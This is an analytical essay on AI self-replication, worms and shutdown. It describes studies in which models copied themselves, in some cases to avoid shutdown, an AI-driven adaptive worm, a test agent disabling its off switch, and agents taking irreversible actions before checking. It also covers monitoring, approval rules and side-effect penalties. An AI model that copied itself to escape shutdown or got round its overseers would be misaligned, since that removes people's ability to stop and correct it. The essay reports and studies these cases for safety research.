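Acting on a mistaken warning can waste money and put people at risk. In 1976, after an outbreak of swine flu at a US army base, the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never came. It stopped the programme after reports that some vaccinated people had developed a rare nerve disorder. Officials can limit these harms by responding in stages. A weak alarm can justify collecting more samples and speeding up work on a test, while closing borders or vaccinating a country needs much stronger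 evidence.

A more precise date for an AMOC collapse might make little difference to climate policy, because cutting emissions reduces the risk whether the threshold is 20 years away or 200. The date would matter more to a government deciding when to build up food reserves or change which crops its farmers grow.

Even a correct warning may not lead to prompt action. Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020, which allowed laboratories around the world to develop tests within days. Most European governments did not impose broad restrictions until March.

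## Self-spreading software as a test of stopping a process without its maker

Nobody has seen a mirror bacterium spread, but people have been releasing computer worms since the 1980s, and engineers have had to stop them without their authors' help. A worm needs no upkeep, so each copy keeps infecting machines even if its author is in prison or regrets releasing it.

### Four worms and their makers

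Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm in November 1988, apparently to measure the size of the internet. The program checked whether a machine already had a copy, but one time in seven it installed another anyway, and copies built up until machines could do little but run them. The usual estimate, a rough guess, is that it reached 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then online. Morris soon realised what was happening and wanted the worm to stop, so catching him would not have helped. A friend posted anonymous instructions for stopping it, but the network was too congested for them to arrive in time. Programmers at several universities analysed the worm and circulated fixes within a day or so.

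In January 2003, the number of machines infected by the Slammer worm doubled about every 8.5 seconds at first. Slammer infected at least 75,000 machines, a total that a single copy could reach in less than two and a half minutes at that rate. It slowed after about three minutes because the copies were sending so much traffic that they slowed each other down, but within ten minutes it had reached about 90 percent of the machines it could infect. Network operators then blocked its traffic. Owners restarted their machines, which erased the worm, and installed a patch that Microsoft had published six months earlier. Nobody has identified the author, and police could not have made an arrest within those ten minutes.

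The WannaCry worm encrypted people's files and demanded payment, hitting more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries in May 2017. Before doing any damage, each copy tried to contact a web address that did not exist, and stopped if it got an answer. About seven hours into the outbreak, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins noticed the address and registered it to track the worm, without knowing that this would prevent most new infections. The United States and Britain blame North Korea for the attack. Arresting the worm's makers that morning might have helped if they had revealed the address sooner, but their absence alone would not have stopped any copies. Hutchins could not decrypt anyone's files, and the worm continued to cause harm. In August 2018, a variant halted production at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC.

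A more recent worm, Shai-Hulud, appeared in September 2025 in npm, the main public library of JavaScript code. It stole developers' credentials and used them to publish infected versions of their other packages. GitHub, which runs npm, removed more than 500 packages and blocked uploads that resembled the worm, while developers replaced their stolen credentials. Because the worm spread through one company's library, that company could delete most of the copies itself. A second wave infected nearly 800 packages in November. Catching the author in September would not have cleaned up the first wave, but it might have prevented the second, if the same person released both.

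### Models told to copy themselves

These worms followed fixed instructions. An AI that spread by itself would also have to install a working copy of its model on another machine. Researchers at Fudan University tested whether existing models could do that.

In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Pan, Dai and colleagues told two freely downloadable models to replicate themselves "as a running instance on the local device". Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in nine of ten trials, and Meta's Llama 3.1-70B in five.

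The set-up made self-copying much easier. Each system started in the folder that held its own code and model, could enter commands directly, and ran inside software that prompted it to plan three steps ahead. The copy went onto the same machine, which had plenty of computing power and no defences to get past. Even so, one system shut down its own model by mistake after flagging another program as a possible obstacle.

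The researchers also report that a system avoided shutdown by copying itself, but they had added code that detected the shutdown signal and prompted the system to replicate first. The result shows what a person could make such a system do, but it is not evidence that the system wanted to survive.

A larger study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), tested whether 32 models could copy themselves to a separate virtual machine that they were allowed to use and that already had basic software installed. Eleven succeeded at least once in ten trials. The smallest of these had about 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), few enough to run on a personal computer. The success rate rose from 10 percent at that size to 70 percent at 123 billion. The paper also describes cases in which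 a system working on an unrelated task found out that people planned to shut it down, and copied itself without being explicitly told to. These cases are more worrying, although the researchers had built the situation to see whether the system would copy itself.

UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, split replication into steps and tested seven leading models on them. The models were good at obtaining computing power but struggled to copy themselves onto it and keep access. Those results are now old. In May 2026, Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, published *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, in which models broke into a deliberately vulnerable server and installed a copy of a model on it. According to the linkpost of the same name, Qwen models copied themselves in 6 to 33 percent of attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 percent, but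 it was copying a Qwen model rather than itself.

If Anthropic had then cut off access to Claude, the Qwen copies would have kept running, and each could have attacked another server. In that case, the AI that started the process would have been gone, and a different AI would have continued it.

### A worm that chooses its own attacks

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, published in June by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, describes the largest test of this kind in 2026. Their worm used a freely available language model to study each machine and decide how to attack it, whereas an ordinary worm relies on one or a few flaws its author picked in advance. The researchers kept the worm inside an isolated virtual network and withheld the details that would help someone rebuild it.

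The network imitated a company with 33 machines. The team ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, starting from a single attacking machine. In the run that the paper shows in detail, the worm took over 27 machines, or 82 percent. The totals suggest a lower average:

| Stage | Attempts that reached it | Share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Attack begun | 954 | 100 percent |
| Flaw correctly identified | 785 | 82 percent |
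| Full control of the machine | 346 | 36 percent |
| Working copy installed | 306 | 32 percent |

If these attempts cover all 15 runs and no machine counts twice, an average run ended with about 23 machines compromised (70 percent of all machines) and copies on about 20 of those (62 percent of all machines). The paper reports that 44 percent of all attempts broke in, but the 346 break-ins are 44 percent of the 785 attempts that had found the flaw.

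About two-thirds of the attempts failed, mostly because the model made mistakes in the code it wrote. The worm still spread because other copies tried again. At a success rate of 32 percent, five independent attempts would have an 85 percent chance of at least one success, though attempts on some machines failed repeatedly.

The researchers did some of the worm's work for it. The model kept making errors when it installed itself from scratch, so they gave it ready-made tools for that step. In the main runs, they also supplied the language model from a shared pool of computers. In a separate test, the worm tried to set up its own model on a stolen machine and succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts.

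The worm took about five days to reach half the network because each target required hundreds of queries to the model. It spread at a roughly constant rate at first, whereas a replicator with plenty of targets should speed up as its copies multiply. The network of 33 machines may have been too small to show this acceleration.

Patching one flaw would not have stopped this worm. Guan and colleagues also tested it on three machines with flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended. Given published information about those flaws, the worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts.

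### Household devices

The Toronto-led worm needed a powerful graphics processor (GPU) somewhere on the network. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic asked whether a worm could work on much cheaper hardware in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. They found that a 9-billion-parameter model could get a language model running on eight of the nine types of device they tried.

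Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, reports that the Anthropic team connected 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each, and ran a model with 26 billion parameters across them. The model produced 0.39 tokens (fragments of words) per second. If breaking into one machine took 300 answers of 500 tokens each, generating them would take four and a half days, which is in line with the doubling time of days that Zhou and Freeman expect.

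In another test, the model GLM-5.2 spread to all eight simulated Android devices in four of five trials. The devices had been left open with no password, so the team treats this result as an upper limit. GLM-5.2 is also larger than the models that might fit on such devices. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps separately but made mistakes when combining them.

The experiments showed a small model running on cheap devices and a larger model spreading between undefended ones, but they did not show one model doing both. Zhou and Freeman project that small models will match GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the same pace, and that small replicators carrying their own models may be possible soon after. AI progress has been fast enough to make that plausible. But the forecast is about scores on a simplified test with undefended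 devices, and real devices often have at least a password.

Saxton tried a much smaller model, with 1 billion parameters, on the hobby computer that controls the lights at home. It produced text faster than Saxton could read, but it also tried to switch on a garage light that does not exist and was not on its list of permitted devices. The next size up, 4 billion parameters, did not fit in memory. This was one evening's test of a harmless task, but a worm would face the same trade-off, since the models that fit on the cheapest devices are also the most likely to make mistakes.

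### Test networks and defended ones

Security specialists have doubted that such results would carry over to real companies. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security expert whom Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes on the Palisade study, compared many test environments to "soft jelly" and thought the outcome might look far less frightening on a network with even moderate monitoring. The 33-machine network was also an easy target. Every machine had at least one planted flaw and could reach every other machine, and there was no antivirus software or active firewall. Guan and colleagues acknowledge this and say that even basic divisions within the network would substantially limit the spread. They also chose not to give their worm the means to hide.

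A worm's reproduction number, R, shows how much these conditions matter. R is roughly the number of machines each copy attacks before someone removes it, multiplied by the share of machines with a usable flaw and the chance that an attack on such a machine succeeds. Suppose each copy attacks 20 machines and 32 percent of attacks on machines with the flaw succeed. If every machine has the flaw, R is 6.4. If only one in ten does, R is 0.64 and the worm dies out. But if nobody is monitoring those same machines and each copy lasts long enough to attack 60 of them, R rises to about 1.9 and the worm spreads. Monitoring can therefore determine whether a worm spreads, even when the share of machines with the flaw stays the same.

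Another objection is that copying a large model means moving hundreds of gigabytes, which network monitoring would probably detect. Sceptical experts make this point in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. The objection is strong for the most capable models but weaker for a model with 9 billion parameters, which can be compressed to about 4.5 gigabytes, the size of a long film. Even Saxton's tiny model was two million times larger than Slammer, which was 376 bytes, so an AI worm is unlikely to match Slammer's speed soon.

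The sceptics' argument is strongest for well-run companies. It is weaker for devices such as cheap TV boxes, which few people monitor and whose manufacturers may never send updates. Organisations with professional staff have also left known flaws open. Microsoft released the patch that would have stopped WannaCry two months before the outbreak, but many organisations had not installed it.

GovAI's *Report Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* asked a small group of experts what would happen if the capability became widely available. Their median estimate of the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected annual damage from worms rose to tens of billions of dollars. These losses are serious but far short of human extinction. To cause extinction, a worm would have to do something worse than damage computers, such as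 disable power and communications long enough to stop repairs.

### When the process is also the agent

Like an epidemic, a worm that carries its own AI model can outlast the AI that started it, but the worm can also make plans. If someone shuts down the original AI, the worm can continue because it doesn't depend on any single machine. Each copy is an agent that can choose a target and change its approach when an attack fails. Whether the catastrophe needs a surviving AI then has no clear yes-or-no answer, because the AI that started it is gone but thousands of AIs much like it are still acting.

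A self-copying AI is arguably no counterexample to the view that human extinction would need an AI that keeps acting, because it keeps acting. But that view is less reassuring if one short lapse in security is enough to produce an agent that nobody can stop by switching it off in one place. The worm in the Toronto experiment could also change its own code, so a copy's aims might differ from the original's and from what its maker intended.

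An AI that copies itself still depends on the people who run the power grid. Copying protects it against the loss of any one machine, but ten thousand infected TV boxes would all shut down if the grid failed.

Whether a provider can stop the process depends on where the model runs. The Fudan team chose downloadable models because a copied program that still sent its questions to OpenAI would stop working as soon as OpenAI turned off the server. If a copy runs its own model, the company that trained the model can't stop it by blocking accounts or refusing requests, and may not know the copy exists.

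Defenders still have options against software that they would lack against an organism in soil and seawater. They can disconnect an infected machine, erase it and restore it from a backup. Software companies can send the same patch to hundreds of millions of machines in a few days, whereas a vaccine has to reach people one at a time. Each patch is less valuable against an adaptive worm, which can look for another flaw but still has to find one.

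Defenders can also disconnect the machines that run the worm's model. In Guan's design, infected machines without a suitable GPU send their queries to infected machines that have one, and only five of the 33 did. Disconnecting those five and the attacker's own computer would leave the other copies in place but unable to plan. The TV boxes matter because if ordinary household devices can run a capable enough model, even in small groups and very slowly, defenders have no short list of machines to disconnect. Stopping the worm then depends on millions of owners who may not know their devices are infected.

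## What monitoring and shutdown achieve before and after the trigger

An off switch works best against a harm that continues only while the AI is running. Suppose a harm would build up evenly over 100 days, and operators shut down the AI behind it on day 10. If the harm depends on the AI, it ends that day, and the shutdown prevents 90 percent of it. If the harm is self-sustaining and has already reached the point where it can continue without the AI, it continues for the other 90 days and the shutdown prevents nothing.

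| When operators shut down the AI | Averted if the harm needs upkeep | Averted if the harm sustains itself and commitment comes with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Before the trigger | 100 percent | 100 percent |
| Day 1 | 99 percent | None |
| Day 10 | 90 percent | None |
| Day 50 | 50 percent | None |

Commitment can also come after the trigger. If it comes on day 30, people have 20 days left after the shutdown, but they have to use them to stop the process itself.

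Operators should act on weaker evidence when they fear a self-sustaining harm than when they fear one that needs the AI's upkeep. Waiting a day to check a suspicion allows 1 percent of the harm if it needs upkeep, but may allow all of it if it is self-sustaining and the AI triggers it that day. Suppose the catastrophe would do 100 times as much damage as a mistaken shutdown. Operators who cannot wait should then stop the AI whenever they put the chance of a trigger above 1 percent. At that threshold, up to 99 in 100 shutdowns would be mistaken, and few companies would keep making them for long.

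### What a late shutdown can still do

Shutting down the AI after the trigger prevents further releases, which matters because the outbreak from the first may die out by chance. If the disease has a reproduction number of 2, stopping the AI after one release instead of ten cuts the chance of an epidemic from near certainty to about 50 percent.

Shutting down the AI after the trigger also keeps it from interfering with the response to an outbreak. An AI that was still running might falsify laboratory results or send health workers to the wrong town. If cases double every three days, they quadruple during a six-day delay.

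RAND argues that an AI using pathogens to cause extinction would have to hunt down isolated survivors. If so, shutting the AI down could save the species even months into the catastrophe, after most people had died.

The records of what the AI did may be the most useful thing left, because they could show what it released, where and when, and whether there were other releases nobody had noticed. In the earlier epidemic example, officials noticed the outbreak at 1,000 cases and had about 30 days before it grew too large to contain. If the records had revealed the release when there was one case, officials would have had about 60 days. Monitoring can therefore help even when it comes too late to prevent the trigger, provided somebody reads the records quickly. Operators should save the AI's logs and working memory before cutting the power, because an abrupt shutdown could erase them.

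All of this assumes that the AI runs in a known place where someone can stop it, which is not true of a worm that carries its own model.

### When stopping does harm

Shutting down an AI also means losing any help it could give. A terrorist may have planned an attack with the same model that hospitals use to read scans and laboratories use to design a vaccine. Operators could block the terrorist's account without cutting off the other users. The choice is harder if they suspect the model itself, because they couldn't trust its advice on ending an epidemic it had caused on purpose.

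Stopping can itself cause harm. The best-known example is solar geoengineering, a proposal to cool the planet by spreading reflective particles high in the atmosphere. The particles fall out within a year or two, so someone would have to keep replacing them, while the carbon dioxide whose warming they offset would stay. If a programme that offset 1 °C of warming stopped suddenly, most of that warming could return within a decade or two, an effect climate scientists call termination shock. The planet would warm by 0.5 to 1 °C per decade during that time, compared with about 0.25 °C today.

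In this case the protection lasts only as long as the upkeep. If an AI controlled the aircraft and calculated the doses, its operators would need to have people or another system ready to take over before switching it off. They would have some time, because a gap of a few weeks would cause little warming. They could also wind the programme down over 50 years, which would add only 0.2 °C per decade. If an AI were balancing a power grid from second to second, its replacement would have to take over immediately.

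### Limits or monitoring

If shutdown achieves so little after the trigger, effort should go into the time before it. People who accept this disagree about how to use that time. Some want to restrict dangerous AI capabilities and materials for everyone and require approval for irreversible actions. Others want to watch for preparations and step in when they find them.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) argue in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* that attackers have the advantage in biology because a single attack can spread around the world before defenders are ready. Their example is the omicron variant of COVID-19, which had infected a quarter of the United States and half of Europe 100 days after scientists detected and sequenced it. They recommend better biosecurity, restricted access to the most dangerous models, and legal liability for developers.

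They also cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to make a new pathogen, and expect AI to increase that number by orders of magnitude. They treat the risk as proportional to the number of capable people, which seems too simple because almost none of those people want to kill anyone, and newcomers may differ from trained biologists. But even if malice is very rare, a larger group is more likely to include an attacker. If one capable person in a million would attempt mass murder, there is about a 3 percent chance that a group of 30,000 includes an attacker, while a group of 3 million probably includes several.

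One argument for monitoring is that a large attack takes many steps, and someone could notice any of them. RAND found that an AI would have to hide a great deal of activity to cause extinction. If monitors have a 5 percent chance of noticing each step, they have about a 10 percent chance of discovering a plot with two steps, 64 percent with 20 steps, and 95 percent with 60. These figures hold only if the chances are independent, but an AI that has found a way to hide one step can probably hide the next in the same way.

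Monitoring also depends on someone acting in time on what it finds. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the 1995 nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway by the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 13 people and seriously injured 5,800. The cult's preparations were long and visible, as the case for monitoring predicts. Japanese police found chemical traces of the nerve agent near the cult's compound about four months before the attack. They planned to raid the compound on 22 March, but the cult attacked on 20 March.

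Monitoring an AI's users is also difficult because so few of them are dangerous. Suppose that 10 of a company's 100 million users are planning an attack, and that its monitoring flags nine of them, along with one in every 10,000 innocent users. Investigators would then have to find the nine among about 10,000 innocent people, which they could do only by checking other evidence, such as what each person had bought.

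Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (September 2026) mentions kill switches and a RAND list of nine strategies against AI-assisted bioweapons as ways to lower the risk. For a self-sustaining harm, neither can replace the other, because the RAND strategies aim to keep anyone from making the weapon, while a kill switch helps with a release only if someone uses it in time.

In most cases, the length of preparation should determine whether monitoring or limiting materials is more useful. Making hundreds of megatons of a greenhouse gas takes factories and years, so monitoring has many chances to detect it. A small group that already has a design and a laboratory may need only a few more steps, so limiting materials helps more there. AI strengthens the case for limits because it shortens preparation. It also moves some of the work onto downloadable models, which no company can monitor, though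 someone still has to order the materials.

### When no single decision matters much

In 2021 Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback, distinguished low-stakes settings, where watching and correcting an AI is enough, from high-stakes ones. A setting is low-stakes if a few of the AI's decisions can never matter much, so people care only about its average behaviour over a long time. Developers can then let the AI make mistakes, collect data on them and retrain it. In a high-stakes setting, one decision can do irreversible damage before developers have retrained the AI.

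Christiano also gave a formal version. Let ρ be the most that any one decision can change the value of the outcome, and let k be the number of decisions the AI makes before developers can retrain it on the results. The aim is to keep the AI's total shortfall over T decisions, compared with a well-behaved AI, within a fixed multiple of:

ρk√T

The total shortfall grows with the square root of T, so the average shortfall per decision shrinks. If ρ = 1, k = 100 and the multiple is 1, the average is at most 1 after 10,000 decisions and at most 0.1 after a million. Mathematicians can prove a bound of this kind for simple learning problems. Christiano expected something similar for neural networks but had no proof.

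The definition of ρ separates the two kinds of harm in this section's opening example. Christiano measures how much a decision matters by supposing that the AI behaves perfectly afterwards. A fraud then counts for very little, because a well-behaved AI would stop after the first email, but releasing a pathogen counts in full, because the epidemic continues however well the AI behaves. A single decision of the second kind can make ρ as large as everything at stake, in which case the bound gives no guarantee.

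Christiano used the low-stakes setting to separate one part of the alignment problem, finding a good training objective, from the problem of preventing rare disasters. He did not mean it as a description of the world. But people can make a setting less dangerous, for example by building in so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. Christiano warned that this would not be enough if people could not understand the steps, because a situation can deteriorate through many steps that each look harmless. The gradual loss of human influence to AI would be a harm of that kind.

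### The value of keeping options open

Economists found a reason to delay irreversible decisions long before anyone applied it to AI. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered developing a wilderness that nobody could later restore. They showed that preserving it has extra value if people may learn more about what it is worth. Economists call this quasi-option value, and it exists even when the decision-maker is not averse to risk.

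The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of its guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains the idea with a choice between farming a piece of land and keeping the forest on it over two periods. With illustrative numbers, farming yields 50 in each period. The standing forest yields 20 in the first period. There is a 40 percent chance that it turns out to contain something valuable, in which case it yields 150 in the second period. Otherwise it yields 10.

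| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Clear the forest now | 50 + 50 | 100 |
| Preserve it for good | 20 + 0.4 × 150 + 0.6 × 10 | 86 |
| Wait, then choose | 20 + 0.4 × 150 + 0.6 × 50 | 110 |

Someone who compared only the first two choices would clear the forest. Waiting is better than either, because the owner can keep the forest if it proves valuable and farm the land if it does not. The quasi-option value is 10, the difference in value between waiting and the better of the two immediate choices.

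The advice changes if the owner can clear the forest now and restore it later at no cost, because clearing first would then be worth 50 + 0.4 × 150 + 0.6 × 50, or 140. It also changes if the owner learns nothing by waiting. The best plan after waiting is then to preserve the forest, for a total of 86, so clearing it now is better.

Waiting also loses value. In the example the loss is 30, the difference between the value of farming and the value of the forest in the first period. If the loss were above 40, clearing the forest at once would be right despite the uncertainty. An AI that waits for permission to send out a vaccine design during an epidemic could cause a large loss of this kind. The OECD makes a similar point about climate policy, where both choices are partly irreversible because nobody can recover money spent on cutting emissions or easily undo the warming.

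Estimates of how much the option is worth differ widely. In a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests, summarised by the OECD, Bulte and colleagues found that it mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about a forest's value. Corrigan and colleagues asked 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa and found that waiting a year to learn more was worth over 75 percent of what they would pay. We can infer little about extinction from either result. For extinction, the argument is strongest when research can settle the question safely, as tests of mirror molecules might do without anyone making a mirror cell.

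### Penalising an AI for closing off options

Some researchers have tried to build this kind of caution into the AI itself. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted an AI that would walk around a vase instead of knocking it over, even if nobody had told it about vases. They subtract a penalty from its reward whenever its actions leave fewer states of the world within reach:

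penalty = average over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(now, s), 0)

R(x, s) measures how easily the AI can get from situation x to state s. The baseline is the situation that the AI's actions are compared to. Breaking a vase makes every state with that vase intact unreachable, so the AI is penalized for it. The AI will still break eggs to make an omelette if the reward is large enough to outweigh the penalty.

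A badly chosen baseline produces strange behaviour. When the baseline was the starting state, the AI in one test took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eating is irreversible. When the baseline was a world in which the AI had never acted, the AI rescued a vase from the belt to collect a reward, then put the vase back so that it would break, as it would have in that world. Krakovna and colleagues settled on comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment.

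With that choice, the comparison can miss delayed harm. Suppose the AI puts a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase is still intact a moment later, so the comparison shows no damage. By the time the vase falls off, doing nothing would no longer save it, so the comparison again shows no damage and the AI is never penalized. The release of a pathogen could go unpenalized in the same way, since nobody is ill on the first day.

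The remedy is to compare two simulated futures, one in which the AI takes its latest action and then does nothing, and one in which it skips that action too. Krakovna and colleagues define doing nothing as having the same effect as being switched off for that step. The comparison therefore measures the effects that make a trigger dangerous, which are those that would follow even if someone shut the AI down immediately after the action.

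The remedy needs a good simulator, and the experiments used a perfect one for a world of a few squares. It also gives less weight to later effects. If each step counts 1 percent less than the one before, permanent damage that begins 100 steps later gets 37 percent of its full weight, and after 500 steps it gets less than 1 percent. If every state counts equally, the penalty also levels off as damage grows. With 100 vases, breaking the first puts half of all combinations of broken and intact vases out of reach, so breaking the other 99 can at most double the penalty. The penalty would therefore differ little between a disaster and a total disaster. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight, which would help if people could say what those states are.

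*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) starts from the observation that correcting an AI's goal is futile once the AI has destroyed what the corrected goal would need. Its method gives the AI a set of randomly chosen extra goals and penalises any action that changes how well the AI could achieve them. Breaking expensive equipment would interfere with many goals, probably including the one the AI's designers meant to give it. The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses, because otherwise an AI could avoid shutdown without being penalised.

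Delayed effects caused one version of this method to fail. In the test, the AI would be shut down after two steps unless it disabled its off switch. Disabling the switch at the first step looked harmless because an AI that did nothing at that step could still disable it at the next. In Turner and colleagues' worked example, the penalty is 1 when it should be 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on each later step, which comes to 250 at the paper's usual setting of γ = 0.996. Versions that simulated nine steps ahead could predict the shutdown, but they would still miss an effect that took ten steps.

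A year later, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tried the method in a game with billions of possible states, where small disturbances can spread (*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, 2020). They scored side effects at the end of each game by comparing certain patterns of cells with what would have been there without the AI. On the task where new cells appeared at random, the penalised AI earned 111 percent of an ordinary AI's reward and caused 39 percent of the side effects. On another task, it earned less reward than the ordinary AI and still caused 63 percent of the side effects. When the researchers raised the penalty far enough, the AI stopped moving.

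Cutting side effects by 61 percent is a good result when they are broken patterns in a game, but it is not enough when they are releases of a dangerous replicator. An AI that would otherwise have made ten releases would still make about four. The penalty also only shapes what the AI learns, so the AI can make harmful mistakes during training.

### Approval before irreversible actions

Nobody can count the reachable states of the real world, and more recent work addresses the simpler question of whether each action can be undone. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), which cites Krakovna's penalty as a precedent, sorts the tools that AI agents use into five classes. These range from tools that only read data, at the bottom, to those that take actions such as sending a message to an outsider, at the top. By default, the AI must ask a person before taking any action in the top three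 classes.

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for fully undoing an action. Someone must have recorded the earlier state, the AI or its user must have the authority to restore it, and no outsider can have seen the change or acted on it. A backup can meet the first condition but not the third, since deleting a public post, for example, does not make its readers forget it.

Of the 536 tools classified, 115 were in the highest class. The labels are drafts and are hard to agree on. When Sufi reviewed 150 of them with an AI's help, 75 of the 148 completed ratings matched the draft and 67 were higher.

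They also applied the approval rule to recordings of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and could identify the harmful action in 29 recorded attacks. A simple rule requiring approval for every change to data would have caught 18, and one that also took into account what the AI had read earlier would have caught all 29. The second rule would have caught the other 11 because it treated a visit to a web page as a possible leak. It would have required about 1.6 approvals per ordinary task. A company running 10,000 tasks a day would get roughly 16,000 requests, and people who approve that many soon stop reading them.

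A different system, *POLAR* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), gives each action a score between 0 and 1 and rejects those below a threshold. An action can score up to 1 if it has an exact inverse, and scores less if its effects can only be compensated for. It scores 0 if it irreversibly uses something up or affects the outside world.

These scores measure whether people can undo an action, not how much harm it does. Nobody can take back a sent message, whether it contains a birthday greeting to a customer or the plans for a pathogen. An approval rule for catastrophes would need to combine reversibility with severity, because a rule based on reversibility alone would make the dangerous request one of 16,000 needing approval.

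Intervening before the trigger would be easier if AI agents knew when to stop and ask. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. Each pair contained a task the agent should do and a nearly identical one it should decline or ask about. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5 percent of pairs, where random choices would achieve at most 25 percent. Some agents raised problems only after acting. For example, when asked to cancel a flight and rebook, they cancelled it, found no suitable replacement and then reported the problem.

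All 17 models now have stronger successors. But Liu and colleagues found that a model's ability to stop at the right time was largely independent of its general ability, so newer models may not be much better at it. The flight example also shows that looking for a replacement before cancelling anything is an easy precaution.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that only better tools, not better models, can make an action easier to undo, for example by letting people cancel an order for a while after placing it. This is true of actions already taken, but a better planner can still leave the irreversible step until last, when it has learned as much as it can, as the forest example suggests.

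### Response and resilience

Prevention will sometimes fail. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in depth against human extinction*, describe three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone. A catastrophe has to get through all three to cause extinction, so the probabilities multiply:

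chance of extinction = chance it starts × chance it then becomes global × chance it then kills everyone

Suppose the three chances are 10 percent, 20 percent and 1 percent. The chance of extinction is then 1 in 5,000, and halving any of the three makes it 1 in 10,000. This is one reason Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think it is usually best to invest heavily in all three layers. Someone who also cares about deaths in catastrophes short of extinction has a reason to favour the first two layers, because billions of people may have died by the time the third matters.

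Some conditions weaken several layers at once. If a war doubled all three chances, the risk would rise eightfold, to 1 in 625. Sienicki and Sienicki note that the same institutions and infrastructure may support both AI control and recovery from a catastrophe. For instance, an AI that disabled a country's communications could delay both its own shutdown and food deliveries.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) observes that much work on AI risk tries to identify and modify dangerous capabilities, and argues that society should also build its ability to adapt. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan go further, calling resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and saying it should become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they do not want to rely on aligning the models or keeping them out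 of the wrong hands.

Resilience is particularly useful against self-sustaining harms because it works even if no one finds or stops whoever started them. Protective equipment for essential workers helps in an epidemic whether it began with a laboratory accident, a terrorist or an AI. Spare power-grid transformers help after a cyberattack or a storm. Such measures would be worth buying even if AI never caused a catastrophe.

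Kapoor and colleagues were announcing a new research organisation and plan to study how to improve resilience, so their case rests more on reasoning than on evidence that particular measures work. Part of their reasoning is that human and organisational change, more than AI's capabilities, will set the pace of AI's effects on society. This also counts against them, because building resilience takes organisational change too, and a small group that wanted to release a pathogen would not have to wait for such change.

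The greatest difficulty is that some harms may have no workable countermeasure. A hospital can prepare for an influenza pandemic because doctors know roughly which drugs, masks and vaccines would help. For mirror bacteria there may be nothing comparable to stockpile, so most of the effort has to go into preventing anyone from creating them.
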